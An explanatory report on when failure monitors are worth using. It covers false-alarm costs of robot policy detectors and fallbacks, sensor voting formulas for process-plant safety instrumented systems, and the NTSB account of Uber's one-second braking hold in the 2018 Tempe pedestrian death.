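A detector that caught every failure at the first step would save all 220 steps per failure, or 0.227 resets. Even then, acting on its alarms would save time overall only if false alarms stopped fewer than 2.8% to 3.3% of successful runs for OpenVLA-OFT, or 2.0% to 2.4% for π0.5. These limits vary with how early the false alarms come and how long the stopped runs would have lasted. At the 5% false-alarm rate that Huang and colleagues chose for their surgical monitor, acting on alarms would lose more time than it saved here, however good the detector was at catching failures.

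Real detectors can also exceed their target false-alarm rate. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues built one modelled on SAFE, a published monitor that reads the policy's internal signals. They set its threshold for 5% false alarms, but it raised them on 26.5% of successful test runs, averaged over three versions. Acting on its alarms added about half a reset to the cost of each completed task. The test tasks were new to the detector, and calibration doesn't guarantee the false-alarm rate on new tasks.

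The usual measures of detector quality would not have shown a buyer that these monitors fail the cost test. The researchers evaluated 15 combinations of monitor and test set on five such measures, including how well the scores separate failed from successful runs and whether alarms come early. The monitors passed 61 of these 75 checks, but none of the 15 combinations passed the cost test. Many of the checks overlap, so the two counts are not independent tests. The cost test was possible to pass, since a decoy monitor that received each run's true outcome in advance passed it on all four test sets.

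Run length caused part of the disagreement. Every failed run lasted until the time limit, so a score that just counted steps separated failures from successes perfectly. When the researchers looked only at an early part of each run, the barely-moving monitor's separation score fell from 0.979 to 0.637, where 0.5 is chance. Römer and colleagues had found a similar length effect in STAC. A plain timer that stopped every run at step 168 added 0.0038 resets per task, far less than the barely-moving monitor did, and the interval for the timer's figure included zero.

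The researchers then chose thresholds to minimise cost instead of targeting 5%. In five of eight cases, the lowest-cost threshold produced no alarms on the test runs, which had the same effect as switching the monitor off.

Monitors did help in some tests where failures were common. On the weakened policies, the SAFE-style monitor did better than never intervening in three of six tests. The largest improvement, 0.043 resets per completed task, came with a policy that failed 34% of the time. At that rate there are about 52 failing runs per 100 successful ones, instead of 16, so the monitor can stop more failures for each false alarm. The tally of 15 does not count these improvements, presumably because it treats runs of the same task as related and so requires stronger evidence.

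### When a failure does damage

All 262 failures were timeouts, and the cost model counts only the time and the reset for a failed run. That may be adequate for a robot that drops wooden blocks. A real arm can break the object, spill a liquid or bend its own gripper, and stopping in time may prevent this.

The formula can include such losses. Let D be the average damage per failure, in resets, that a timely stop avoids. If one failure in a hundred breaks a part worth 100 resets and the others do no harm, D is 1. Each caught failure then saves D in addition to the robot time. The expected cost of completing a task without a monitor also rises by pD / (1 − p), because some attempts will fail and do damage before one succeeds. The extended formula is

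f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d × [c × (T_f − t_d) + D] / [Δ + C_never + pD / (1 − p)].

This extension and the figures below are original calculations from RESCUE's published inputs, not results of the study. The last column assumes that the alarm comes before the damage in only half of the caught failures.

| Damage per failure, in resets | Break-even rate if every alarm on a failing run beats the damage | Break-even rate if half do |
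|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 10.9% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 25.1% | 12.9% |
| 10 | 49.8% | 25.1% |

At its measured false-alarm rate of 7.25%, the barely-moving monitor becomes worthwhile when a failure does damage equivalent to about 0.6 resets, if the alarm always comes before the damage. If it does so only half the time, the threshold rises to about 1.3 resets. The second assumption is probably closer to the truth for this monitor. In the study's opening example, a loose grasp drops a block where the arm can't easily reach it, and the arm keeps trying until time runs out. An alarm for lack of progress comes after the drop, too late to protect a fragile object.

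The finding that monitors were not worth using applies to robots whose failures only waste time. It may not hold for surgery, where Römer and colleagues thought more false alarms could be justified.

### The price of a reset

The other assumption is that a reset costs ten times as much as a typical successful run. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues varied the cost of a successful run from 0.05 to 0.5 resets. The barely-moving monitor still cost more than it saved, though the excess shrank from 0.087 to 0.055 resets per completed task. With the same inputs, the formula gives a break-even cost of about 1.3 resets per successful run, well above the range they tested.

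Some real robots may be beyond that point. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) reports measurements from a robot that practises tasks and can ask a person for a reset. In the condition that took less time per success, each success took about 50 seconds of robot time, including failed attempts, and a requested reset took 8.8 seconds. If a second of the person's time costs the same as a second of the robot's, a reset there costs much less than a success, and the barely-moving monitor could be worth using even if failures cause no damage. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and the 50 seconds cover more than one attempt. It also leaves out the cost of keeping somebody nearby, and a technician who has to walk across a warehouse will take far longer than 8.8 seconds.

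The model also assumes that a fresh attempt has the usual chance of success. That is doubtful if the cause of the failure remains, such as a smeared camera or an object the policy does not recognise. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, Jain and Vedam (2026) calculated this effect for software agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task in many steps. A monitor that classified 90% of runs correctly could lower the success rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 35, depending only on how likely the restarted attempt was to succeed. That range follows if half of all attempts fail and the restart's chance of success varies from zero to 80%. They also examined recorded runs of a coding agent, but had too little data to tell whether restarting or continuing was better in any of 103 comparisons.

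### Why a gentler fallback was not enough

In RESCUE, excess cost fell by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4, depending on the monitor, when alarms triggered the recovery script instead of a reset. The script takes at most 30 steps, equivalent to about 0.03 resets, and the run then continues. If lost time were the only harm, using the script would cut the cost of a false alarm by a factor of about 40. The observed reduction was smaller, which suggests that the script also spoiled some runs that would have succeeded. Each of those runs still ends in a reset and another attempt.

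The script also loses the saving that a reset guarantees, because a failing run that it does not rescue continues to the time limit. It helps only by rescuing runs, and the alarms often came too late for that. The barely-moving monitor raised its alarm at step 133 on average, but the median last step from which the script could rescue a run was 64. With either fallback, no monitor was clearly better than never intervening on the two main test sets. The best result saved 0.006 resets per task, with an interval from a saving of 0.020 to an increase of 0.014.

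Other experiments from 2026 also found that a fallback's benefit depends on how many failures it rescues and how many successes it spoils. According to *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), intervening raises a software agent's success rate only when its failure rate exceeds b / (r + b), where r is the share of failing runs that the fallback rescues and b is the share of successful runs that it spoils.

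*Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites RESCUE and reports both shares for a robot. Its supervisor, a general vision-language model, watches a policy in simulated kitchens. If progress stalls, it rewords the instruction and, if that fails, briefly moves the arm itself. In 200 test scenes, it rescued 37 of the policy's 85 failures and turned 11 of its 115 successes into failures, which raised the success rate from 57.5% to 70.5%. By the condition above, such a supervisor raises the success rate when the policy fails more than about 18% of the time. With the same shares, a policy that failed 13.7% of the time, like OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, would gain about 6 successes in every 100 runs and lose about 8. This is only a rough estimate, because both shares may well change with the policy.

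In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, Landeg and Tambe (2026) tested an even simpler fallback. After an alarm, the arm retraces its recent movements and the policy tries again from there. On long simulated tasks, backtracking raised the success rate by 7.4 percentage points for a policy that failed 39% of the time, and by 1.6 points for one that failed 5.3% of the time. On shorter tasks where the policies already succeeded more than 90% of the time, the change ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.3. In one group of tasks, a policy had 124 successes for every failure. Turning 1% of those successes into failures would cancel the benefit of rescuing every failure.

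Their threshold tests show that the right sensitivity also depends on the fallback. With a strict threshold, the detector for π0.5 flagged 80% of failing runs and 2.0% of successful ones. With a looser threshold, it flagged 96% of failing runs and 6.1% of successful ones. When the arm always retraced 50 steps, the strict threshold raised success on the long tasks by 1.6 points and the looser one raised it by 0.8. When the arm could retrace up to 150 steps, the looser threshold lowered success by 1.9 points. The researchers suspect that the long retreats used up too much of the time limit.

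The choice of repair can matter as much as the detector. In *CheckVLA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) restarted simulated runs from the first alarm and tried several ways for the policy to rewrite its remaining movements. Rewriting them freely rescued 10.1% and harmed 8.9%. With the same alarms, blending the new movements with the old plan, and departing further from that plan as the risk score rose, rescued 16.9% and harmed 2.8%.

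If the fallback is to ask a person, the confidence a robot needs to act without asking falls as the penalty for asking rises. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a robot that has already failed and can either try the repair that fits its diagnosis or ask first. With a penalty of 1 unit per question, the robot should ask unless it is at least 82% sure of its diagnosis. That threshold falls to 59% at 3 units and 24% at 6 units, and at 10 units the robot should never ask.

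Operators can estimate the effects of a fallback before they deploy it. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 tasks, run with and without intervention. In one such pilot, on simulated household tasks, the agent failed about 89% of the time, and intervention rescued 12% of failures and spoiled 56% of successes. At those rates, intervention helps only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time, and in the full test it raised success by 2.8 points. The same detector design had cut another agent's success on a question-answering test by more than 25 points, even though it ranked runs well. A pilot of this size works less well for a robot that rarely fails. At a failure rate of 13.7%, 50 tasks contain about seven failures, too few to show what share the fallback would rescue.

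## Voting among sensors in process-plant shutdown systems

A 50-task pilot reveals little about a robot that rarely fails. Process plants have a harder version of this problem, because years can pass between emergencies that call for an automatic shutdown. Engineers at oil, gas and chemical plants therefore use the failure rates of a shutdown system's parts to calculate how likely it is to do nothing in an emergency and how often it will stop the plant for no reason. If they install several sensors, they also decide how many must agree before the plant shuts down.

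### What a safety instrumented system does

A safety instrumented system consists of sensors, a controller, and valves or switches that bring a plant to a safe state when conditions become dangerous. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes one that protects a tank. A transmitter measures the pressure, and the controller closes a valve if the reading exceeds a limit set higher than the one for an ordinary alarm. The transmitter and controller are the monitor, and closing the valve is the fallback. Engineers use the term "demand" for a real event that requires the system to act.

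Two international standards govern these systems. IEC 61508 covers all industries, and IEC 61511 is its version for the process industry. For functions that rarely have to act, the main measure is the *probability of failure on demand*, the average probability that the function cannot act when needed. The standards define four safety integrity levels. Level 1 requires a probability below 0.1, and each higher level lowers the limit by a factor of ten.

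The *spurious trip rate* is how often the function acts when there is no demand. According to Ye's *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (2020), IEC 61511 requires designers to specify the highest acceptable rate for each function. Neither standard gives a formula for calculating the rate, and Ye writes that safety engineers often ignore the requirement because they class spurious trips as "safe" failures.

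Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, distinguish three events. In a spurious operation, a single component activates without a demand. In a spurious trip, the whole safety function does. A spurious shutdown stops part or all of the process. Voting keeps one sensor's spurious operation from causing a spurious trip.

### Why a needless shutdown is dangerous

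A spurious shutdown interrupts production, strains equipment and requires a restart. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reports that process safety incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operation. That figure comes from a 1992 survey of large property losses. The board also cites a 2010 oil refining study in which half of all incidents happened during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. Of the 38 significant incidents the board investigated between 1998 and 2005, three happened during startup of continuous processes and together caused 22 deaths and more than 170 injuries (CSB, 2005).

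CCPS's *Startup Hazards* (2005), a safety bulletin for plant workers, lists reasons for the extra risk. Operators have little practice at starting up, their instructions may be inexact, and valves may be in the wrong position. Operators may also be tired after long hours during the shutdown and under pressure to resume production. At a Bayer CropScience plant in West Virginia in 2008, a vessel exploded during a restart and killed two people. The CSB found that the company had not tested and calibrated the equipment first or adequately trained the operators on a new control system.

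Bayer had planned that outage, and none of these figures is specifically for restarts after spurious trips. Such a restart may be easier because the equipment has not changed, or harder because nobody has had time to prepare. Ye also warns that frequent trips undermine the trust of operators, who may then bypass the function, much as some factory workers do with machine guards.

### Formulas for both errors

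A sensor can fail in a way that stops it from detecting an emergency, and the failure may go unnoticed until the next test. Let λ_D be the rate of such hidden dangerous failures and τ the time between tests. The probability that the sensor has failed is close to zero just after a test and rises almost linearly to about λ_D × τ just before the next one, so its average is about λ_D × τ / 2. This average is the probability of failure on demand for a single sensor.

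Let λ_S be the rate at which a sensor falsely calls for a shutdown, and R the average time staff need to find and repair the fault. Part of λ_S results from a deliberate design choice. Designers usually make devices fail-safe, so that losing power or signal has the same effect as a real alarm, and Lundteigen notes that this can raise the spurious trip rate.

In a voting arrangement, a set number of the installed sensors must signal for a shutdown before the system acts. The failure probabilities below come from Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, and the trip rates come from Ye. For now, these figures leave out failures that several sensors share.

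| Sensors that must agree | Probability of failure on demand | Spurious trip rate |
|---|---|---|
| One out of one | λ_D τ / 2 | λ_S |
| One out of two | (λ_D τ)² / 3 | 2 λ_S |
| Two out of two | λ_D τ | 2 λ_S² R |
| Two out of three | (λ_D τ)² | 6 λ_S² R |

With one-out-of-two voting, the system misses an emergency only if both sensors have failed, but a false signal from either one stops the plant. With two-out-of-two voting, a hidden failure in either sensor disables the system, but a needless stop requires false signals from both. The first false signal can come from either sensor, at a rate of 2λ_S, where λ_S is the rate for one sensor. The other sensor must then give a false signal before staff repair the first, which has probability λ_S × R, where R is the repair time.

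Two-out-of-three voting protects against a single fault of either kind. Each error could come from any of three pairs of sensors, so each formula is three times the one for a pair in which both sensors must fail to cause that error. The formulas are approximations that hold when λ_D × τ and λ_S × R are much smaller than 1.

### The four arrangements compared

Suppose each sensor has one hidden dangerous failure per million hours, as in Lundteigen's examples, and staff test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. Then λ_D × τ is 0.00876. For illustration, suppose also that each sensor sends a false shutdown signal once in ten years and that a repair takes 72 hours, or 0.0082 years.

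| Sensors that must agree | Emergencies missed | Average time between spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One out of one | 1 in 228 | 10 years |
| One out of two | 1 in 39,000 | 5 years |
| Two out of two | 1 in 114 | 6,100 years |
| Two out of three | 1 in 13,000 | 2,000 years |

Adding a second sensor makes either missed emergencies or spurious trips much rarer, but doubles the rate of the other. Two-out-of-three voting makes missed emergencies 57 times rarer than a single sensor does, and spurious trips about 200 times rarer.

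Those long intervals depend on quick repairs. The textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems*, on GlobalSpec, explains that the formulas assume staff notice when a single sensor in a voting group calls for a shutdown, for example because an alarm reports the discrepancy. If nobody noticed until the yearly test, the two-out-of-three group would trip spuriously about once every 40 years instead of once every 2,000.

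### When sensors fail together

Sensors in the same group often fail for the same reason. They may be the same model, be exposed to the same heat, or have been calibrated wrongly by the same technician. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It is usually modeled with the beta-factor model, in which a share β of each sensor's failures affects all the sensors in the group at once. Lundteigen gives typical β values of 1% to 10% for hidden dangerous failures.

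For one-out-of-two and two-out-of-three voting, the model adds β × λ_D × τ / 2 to the probability of failure on demand. For two-out-of-two and two-out-of-three voting, it adds β × λ_S to the spurious trip rate. The terms in the earlier table that contain a square shrink by a factor of (1 − β)², because fewer failures are now independent. With β at 5% for both kinds of failure, the example becomes:

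| Sensors that must agree | Emergencies missed | Average time between spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One out of one | 1 in 228 | 10 years |
| One out of two | 1 in 4,100 | 5.1 years |
| Two out of two | 1 in 117 | 194 years |
| Two out of three | 1 in 3,500 | 184 years |

When one sensor failure in 20 affects every sensor at once, these shared failures cause 76% of the missed emergencies in the two-out-of-three arrangement and 92% of its spurious trips. Adding more sensors cannot bring either error below one-twentieth of a single sensor's rate. If all failures were independent, adding a fourth sensor and still requiring two to agree would make missed emergencies over 100 times rarer. With 5% of failures shared, it cuts them by only 24% and makes spurious trips 8% more frequent.

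In this example, shared failures become the main cause of spurious trips once β, the fraction of failures that are shared, exceeds about 0.5%, and the main cause of missed emergencies once it exceeds about 1.7%.

Shared failures slightly reduce how often a two-out-of-two system loses its protection and how often a one-out-of-two system trips falsely, a result that exida, a functional-safety company, calls counterintuitive. When two sensors fail together, a two-out-of-two system loses its protection once instead of twice. Likewise, two simultaneous false signals cause one trip in a one-out-of-two system instead of two. Ye's formula ignores the effect on false trips, which changes the trip rate here by only 2.5%.

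The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that shared causes affect all three sensors, when a cause that affects just two is enough to defeat two-out-of-three voting. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, compare it with the PDS method, a Norwegian approach that doubles the shared term in the trip rate for two-out-of-three voting. By that method, the trips in the example would happen about once in 96 years. They also warn that β for spurious trips may differ from β for dangerous failures, because the causes differ. For instance, a stuck actuator can stop a valve from closing but cannot make it close too early.

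Shared failures also change which arrangement is safest. With them included, one-out-of-two voting in the example misses only slightly fewer emergencies than two-out-of-three. If a real emergency occurs once in ten years, two-out-of-three voting misses one extra emergency in about 217,000 years and avoids about 41,000 spurious trips in that time. If more than one restart in 41,000 leads to an accident as bad as a missed emergency, one-out-of-two voting causes more accidents than it prevents. Other protection would stop some missed emergencies from becoming accidents, which strengthens the case for two-out-of-three.

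Better sensor voting does not make the rest of the system more reliable. One of Lundteigen's worked examples has three sensors with two-out-of-three voting, one controller, and two valves, either of which can stop the flow. Assuming that 5% of sensor failures and 10% of valve failures are shared raises the probability of failure on demand from 0.00075 to 0.0022. This is a threefold increase that lowers the system from safety integrity level 3 to level 2, although Lundteigen describes it as roughly a doubling within level 2. The valves account for about two-thirds of the final value and the sensors for 13%. A robot's brakes and its link to a remote operator can limit the reliability of its fallback in the same way.

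### What carries over to robots

A robot's designer can also use voting among monitors. FIPER, for example, requires both of its scores to be high, which is a two-out-of-two vote. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of failures and raise a false alarm on 5% of successful runs. If their errors were independent, two-out-of-three voting would miss 2.8% of failures and raise false alarms on 0.7% of successful runs. This false-alarm rate would be below the break-even rate of about 1% for the barely-moving monitor in RESCUE. But if a fifth of each monitor's errors were common to all three, the false-alarm rate would be about 1.5%, and resetting after every alarm would again do more harm than good.

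Learned monitors probably share far more of their errors than pressure sensors do. Lundteigen lists features that make devices fail together, including identical components, a shared environment and similar software logic. Copies of a neural network trained on the same images and fed by the same camera have all of these, and can give the same wrong answer, as they did in the aircraft study. Ideally, according to Lundteigen, redundant devices use different technologies. For a robot, that could mean checking a camera-based monitor against a force sensor in the wrist, which bad lighting doesn't affect.

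Voting also cannot remove a false alarm caused by something outside the monitors. Lundteigen and Rausand count such false demands separately from equipment faults. Their examples are sunlight that sets off a fire detector and the real but harmless flame of a welder's torch. Three identical flame detectors facing the torch will all signal a shutdown. Similarly, an unfamiliar but harmless scene will trigger all three monitors if each is designed to detect unfamiliar scenes, and a robot in a public place encounters such scenes all the time.

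A plant's designers usually know which state is safe, and at an oil or gas facility it is normally a shutdown. Some chemical processes, however, have to run until a reaction is complete, and a spurious closure of the valve at a separator's outlet can itself create a hazard. In an aircraft, the safe state is to continue to the nearest suitable airport. A robot's safe state may change from one minute to the next. An arm can stop safely above an empty table, but if it stops while tilting a full beaker, the liquid may spill. A trip rate that counts every stop as a "safe" failure is misleading in the second case.

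Failure rates are the hardest part to transfer to robots. Engineers can look up a pressure transmitter's failure rate in a handbook or get it from the manufacturer, and the formulas treat that rate as constant. A learned monitor has no such rate, because its errors depend on its inputs. These errors resemble what IEC 61511 calls systematic failures, which recur whenever the same conditions do and disappear only when somebody corrects the underlying fault. For example, a smoke detector of the wrong type can pass every electrical test and still never detect smoke. A yearly test restores confidence in a transmitter, but a learned monitor that passes its test in one building may fail in another on the same day.

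The plants' figures are less reliable than the formulas suggest. Lundteigen writes that manufacturers leave systematic faults out of their failure rates, although such faults are probably the largest contributor in practice. Engineers therefore also update the rates with failures recorded at working plants. A robot operator would have to start with records of this kind, keep them separately for each site, and begin again after each software update that changes the monitor.

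## Uber's one-second braking delay and the Tempe death, 2018

A designer can also filter out false alarms by waiting briefly to see whether they clear. Uber's self-driving test cars waited one second before emergency braking for this reason. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

The fullest account is the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The delay was one of several failures. The car's software took more than four seconds to work out that Herzberg was crossing its path, and the one-second delay then used up most of the 1.2 seconds that were left. The operator in the driver's seat was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television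 show. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic braking.

### From detection to impact

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with sensors and driving software. It drove itself along mapped test routes while one operator watched the road, ready to take over. Radar detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) from her, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her 0.4 seconds later.

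| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | no path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | driving along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown object | standing still, or driving along the left lane |
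| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | riding along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | unknown object | standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane; the planned swerve no longer works, and the one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | in the car's lane; the wait ends, an alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
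| 0.02 | 39.0 | | the operator turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The car had slowed slightly before the impact, mostly because it was approaching an intersection where it was due to turn right.

The software predicted an object's path from its type and its past positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions, which would have shown that Herzberg was moving sideways across the road. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified the person as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg. Uber had reason to expect such crossings. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met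 people crossing between intersections, and its training course covered them.

### Three decisions about emergency braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.71 g) or a jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, of more than 5 m/s³. When it detected an emergency, the car withheld its planned braking for one second, a delay Uber called *action suppression*. This was meant to let the software check the hazard and look for another path, or let the operator take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the second began. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would make the unfinished software carry out needless extreme manoeuvres.

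When the second was over, the car followed a separate rule. If braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision, it braked as hard as they allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical paper from the same investigation, gives Uber's reason for the one-second hold but none for this rule.

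The two decisions worked badly together. An emergency was defined as a hazard that permitted braking could not avoid. After the one-second hold the car was closer, so permitted braking was even less likely to be enough, unless the hazard had moved or the software had found a way around it. As Uber intended, false alarms that cleared during the hold caused no hard braking. But a hazard that lasted the whole second was more likely to be real, and for most of those the car would only slow gradually. The NTSB accepted that a momentary hold may be reasonable from a technical perspective, but concluded that the rule against braking to soften a crash increased the risk of testing on public roads.

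Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking switched off whenever Uber's software took control, but for a different reason. Volvo and Uber told investigators that their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems called for braking.

Early press coverage treated these decisions as one. Fortune (2018) reported that Uber disabled Volvo's braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". But the preliminary report, as KQED quotes it, uses that phrase to explain why emergency braking was unavailable while the car was under computer control. That explanation fits Uber's own limits on braking. According to the final report, Uber disabled Volvo's braking because of the radar and brake conflicts.

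Volvo later simulated the crash with its own safety systems switched on and 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations the car missed her because it slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, and the real car was travelling just above the 43 mph limit for Volvo's pedestrian braking. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety centre, partly supports the simulation. At the Tempe car's speed, a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or hit it at a much lower speed.

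### What one second cost

An idealised calculation gives a sense of what was at stake. A car travelling at speed v that begins to brake at a steady rate a when it is t seconds from a person has a distance of v × t left. It covers that distance and arrives at a speed of

√(v² − 2 × a × v × t).

At 40 mph (17.9 metres per second), a car travels 21.5 metres in 1.2 seconds. Braking at 7 m/s² over that distance cuts the impact speed to about 10 mph. If braking starts one second later, only 3.6 metres remain and the impact speed is about 37 mph. Because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, the earlier braking removes about 94% of the car's energy, compared with about 16% for the later braking. The earlier braking also delays the car's arrival by about 0.7 seconds, enough time for a person to walk roughly a metre at normal pace.

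This calculation leaves out the time braking force takes to build up, which was long under Uber's jerk limit. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time that was left. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s³, which shortens the build-up to 0.35 seconds. The table shows the calculation with each limit, still starting from 40 mph.

| How braking builds up | Impact speed if braking starts at 1.2 s | Impact speed if it starts at 0.2 s |
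|---|---|---|
| instantly | 10 mph | 37 mph |
| at 20 m/s³, the limit after the crash | 18 mph | 39 mph |
| at 5 m/s³, the limit at the time | 31 mph | 40 mph |

Under the limits in force that night, the one-second hold raised the impact speed by about 9 mph, not 27. The estimate also depends on the starting speed. With instant braking 1.2 seconds before the crash, a car traveling at the recorded 43.2 mph would have hit at about 16 mph instead of 10.

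Removing the hold alone would have changed little. The collision was already unavoidable within Uber's braking limits 1.2 seconds before impact, so the rule against braking hard just to soften a crash would have applied at once, and the car would have sounded its alert and started slowing gradually one second sooner. Removing that rule alone would have allowed hard braking only in the last 0.2 seconds. Uber would have had to remove both to get the lower speeds in the table.

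The collision was unavoidable only under those limits. Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 times gravity on that road. At that rate, it needed about 21 metres to stop from 43.2 mph and had about 22, judging by the log. Any brake delay would have used up the difference, but the impact would have been slow.

UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn't Set to Stop* quotes a less favourable estimate from Dr. Humphreys, who calculated that 1.3 seconds of braking could have cut the car's speed from 43 to 24 mph. He appears to have assumed exactly 1.3 seconds of braking, although a braking car would have taken longer than that to reach the pedestrian.

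These figures cover the last 1.2 seconds before impact. The software had detected Herzberg 4.4 seconds before that period began, so its failure to predict her path wasted far more time than the one-second hold did.

### One operator instead of two

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one in the driver's seat to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. About five months before the crash, it gave both jobs to the driver. Uber told the NTSB that a new tablet had made recording simple enough for one person and that the change let it run more cars. The NTSB found that the change gave the remaining operator more to do, including tablet work that at times required looking away from the road. The change also removed a colleague who might have seen a hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road. According to Beene and Levin (2019), in *The Self-Driving Uber That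 Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*, General Motors' Cruise was still using two people.

Each car had a camera facing its lone operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones, and dismissed nine of them. It could not document how often it checked recordings, and said the checks usually followed a report of a possible violation. Nobody had reported the Tempe operator, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her recordings.

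The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their growing complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by the state of Arizona. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division and no formal safety plan. The head of operations also acted as safety manager but had no experience in that work. Instead of a plan, the unit relied on a list of company values. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that one of them was "Sometimes we fail, but failure makes us smarter." Uber said that it had safety policies and procedures, though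 not a formal plan.

### Press reports of pressure for a smooth ride

The NTSB attributes the one-second delay to concern about false alarms and does not mention passenger comfort. The claim that Uber wanted a smoother ride comes from press reports, mostly with unnamed sources. Jalopnik's *Uber Self-Driving Car 'Detected' Pedestrian Killed In Crash* cites a May 2018 report by the technology news site The Information, in which two unnamed people briefed on the matter said Uber had tuned its software to react less to "false positives", such as a plastic bag blowing over the road. A passage quoted in Hot Air's *Self-driving Uber involved in fatal crash sensed pedestrian but did not react* (2018) gives comfort as the motive and contrasts Uber's aim with rival cars that braked suddenly for no visible reason. When Phoenix New Times asked Uber whether anything in The Information's story was wrong,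 the company identified no errors and declined to discuss the crash during the investigation.

The story was partly misleading about the mechanism. According to the 4brad blog post *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth*, Uber had limited emergency braking in general to avoid sudden braking for false positives of any kind, and the software did not single out Herzberg as a harmless object. The NTSB's account supports this.

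Business Insider, citing employees and documents it had seen, reported that Uber switched off emergency braking features partly to impress its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a test ride planned for around April 2018. Former workers also said that the project's leaders feared he might close the unit if the car braked erratically, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). In Business Insider's *We have screwed up*, Khosrowshahi makes the admission in the title when staff ask about the unit's culture, but that does not confirm the story about the ride.

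These reports make pressure for a smooth ride plausible, but they refer to emergency braking in general. They do not show whether managers meant the hold, the rule against braking to soften a crash, or the disabling of Volvo's system, which the investigation explained on technical grounds. Fear of false alarms and a desire for comfort would both have led engineers to the same setting, so the setting does not show which motive was stronger. Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017, so a needless hard stop in March 2018 would have bothered an employee and perhaps the driver behind. Comfort mattered mainly for demonstrations and for a future service.

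In a leaked email, Robbie Miller, a manager in the unit, warned senior managers of frequent accidents, according to Sherman (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*. Corbett (2018), in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, dates the email to a few days before the crash. It is better evidence of an ignored warning than of pressure to make rides comfortable. Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode in the 18 months before Herzberg's death. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car, so the count alone does not show that the software drove badly.

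Public reporting rules can create similar pressure. California requires companies to report each year how often their self-driving systems disengage, or hand control back to a person. The NTSB cites the criticism that a developer can lower this figure by raising the threshold for disengaging, and so operate closer to the limit of what is safe. A cautious developer would look worse because it would report more disengagements.

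### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then it had shortened the braking delay in stages, testing the effect of each, and then removed it. The car could brake hard even if that would only make a crash less severe. The software kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, and it could predict that pedestrians might cross anywhere. Volvo's warning and braking systems also stayed on. Within about nine months, Uber had resolved the conflict that had justified switching them off by moving its own radars to another frequency and working with Volvo on which system's braking command would take priority.

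Uber ran the crash data through its new software and reported that the software would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. In that simulation, better prediction prevented the crash without emergency braking, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of the one-second braking delay.

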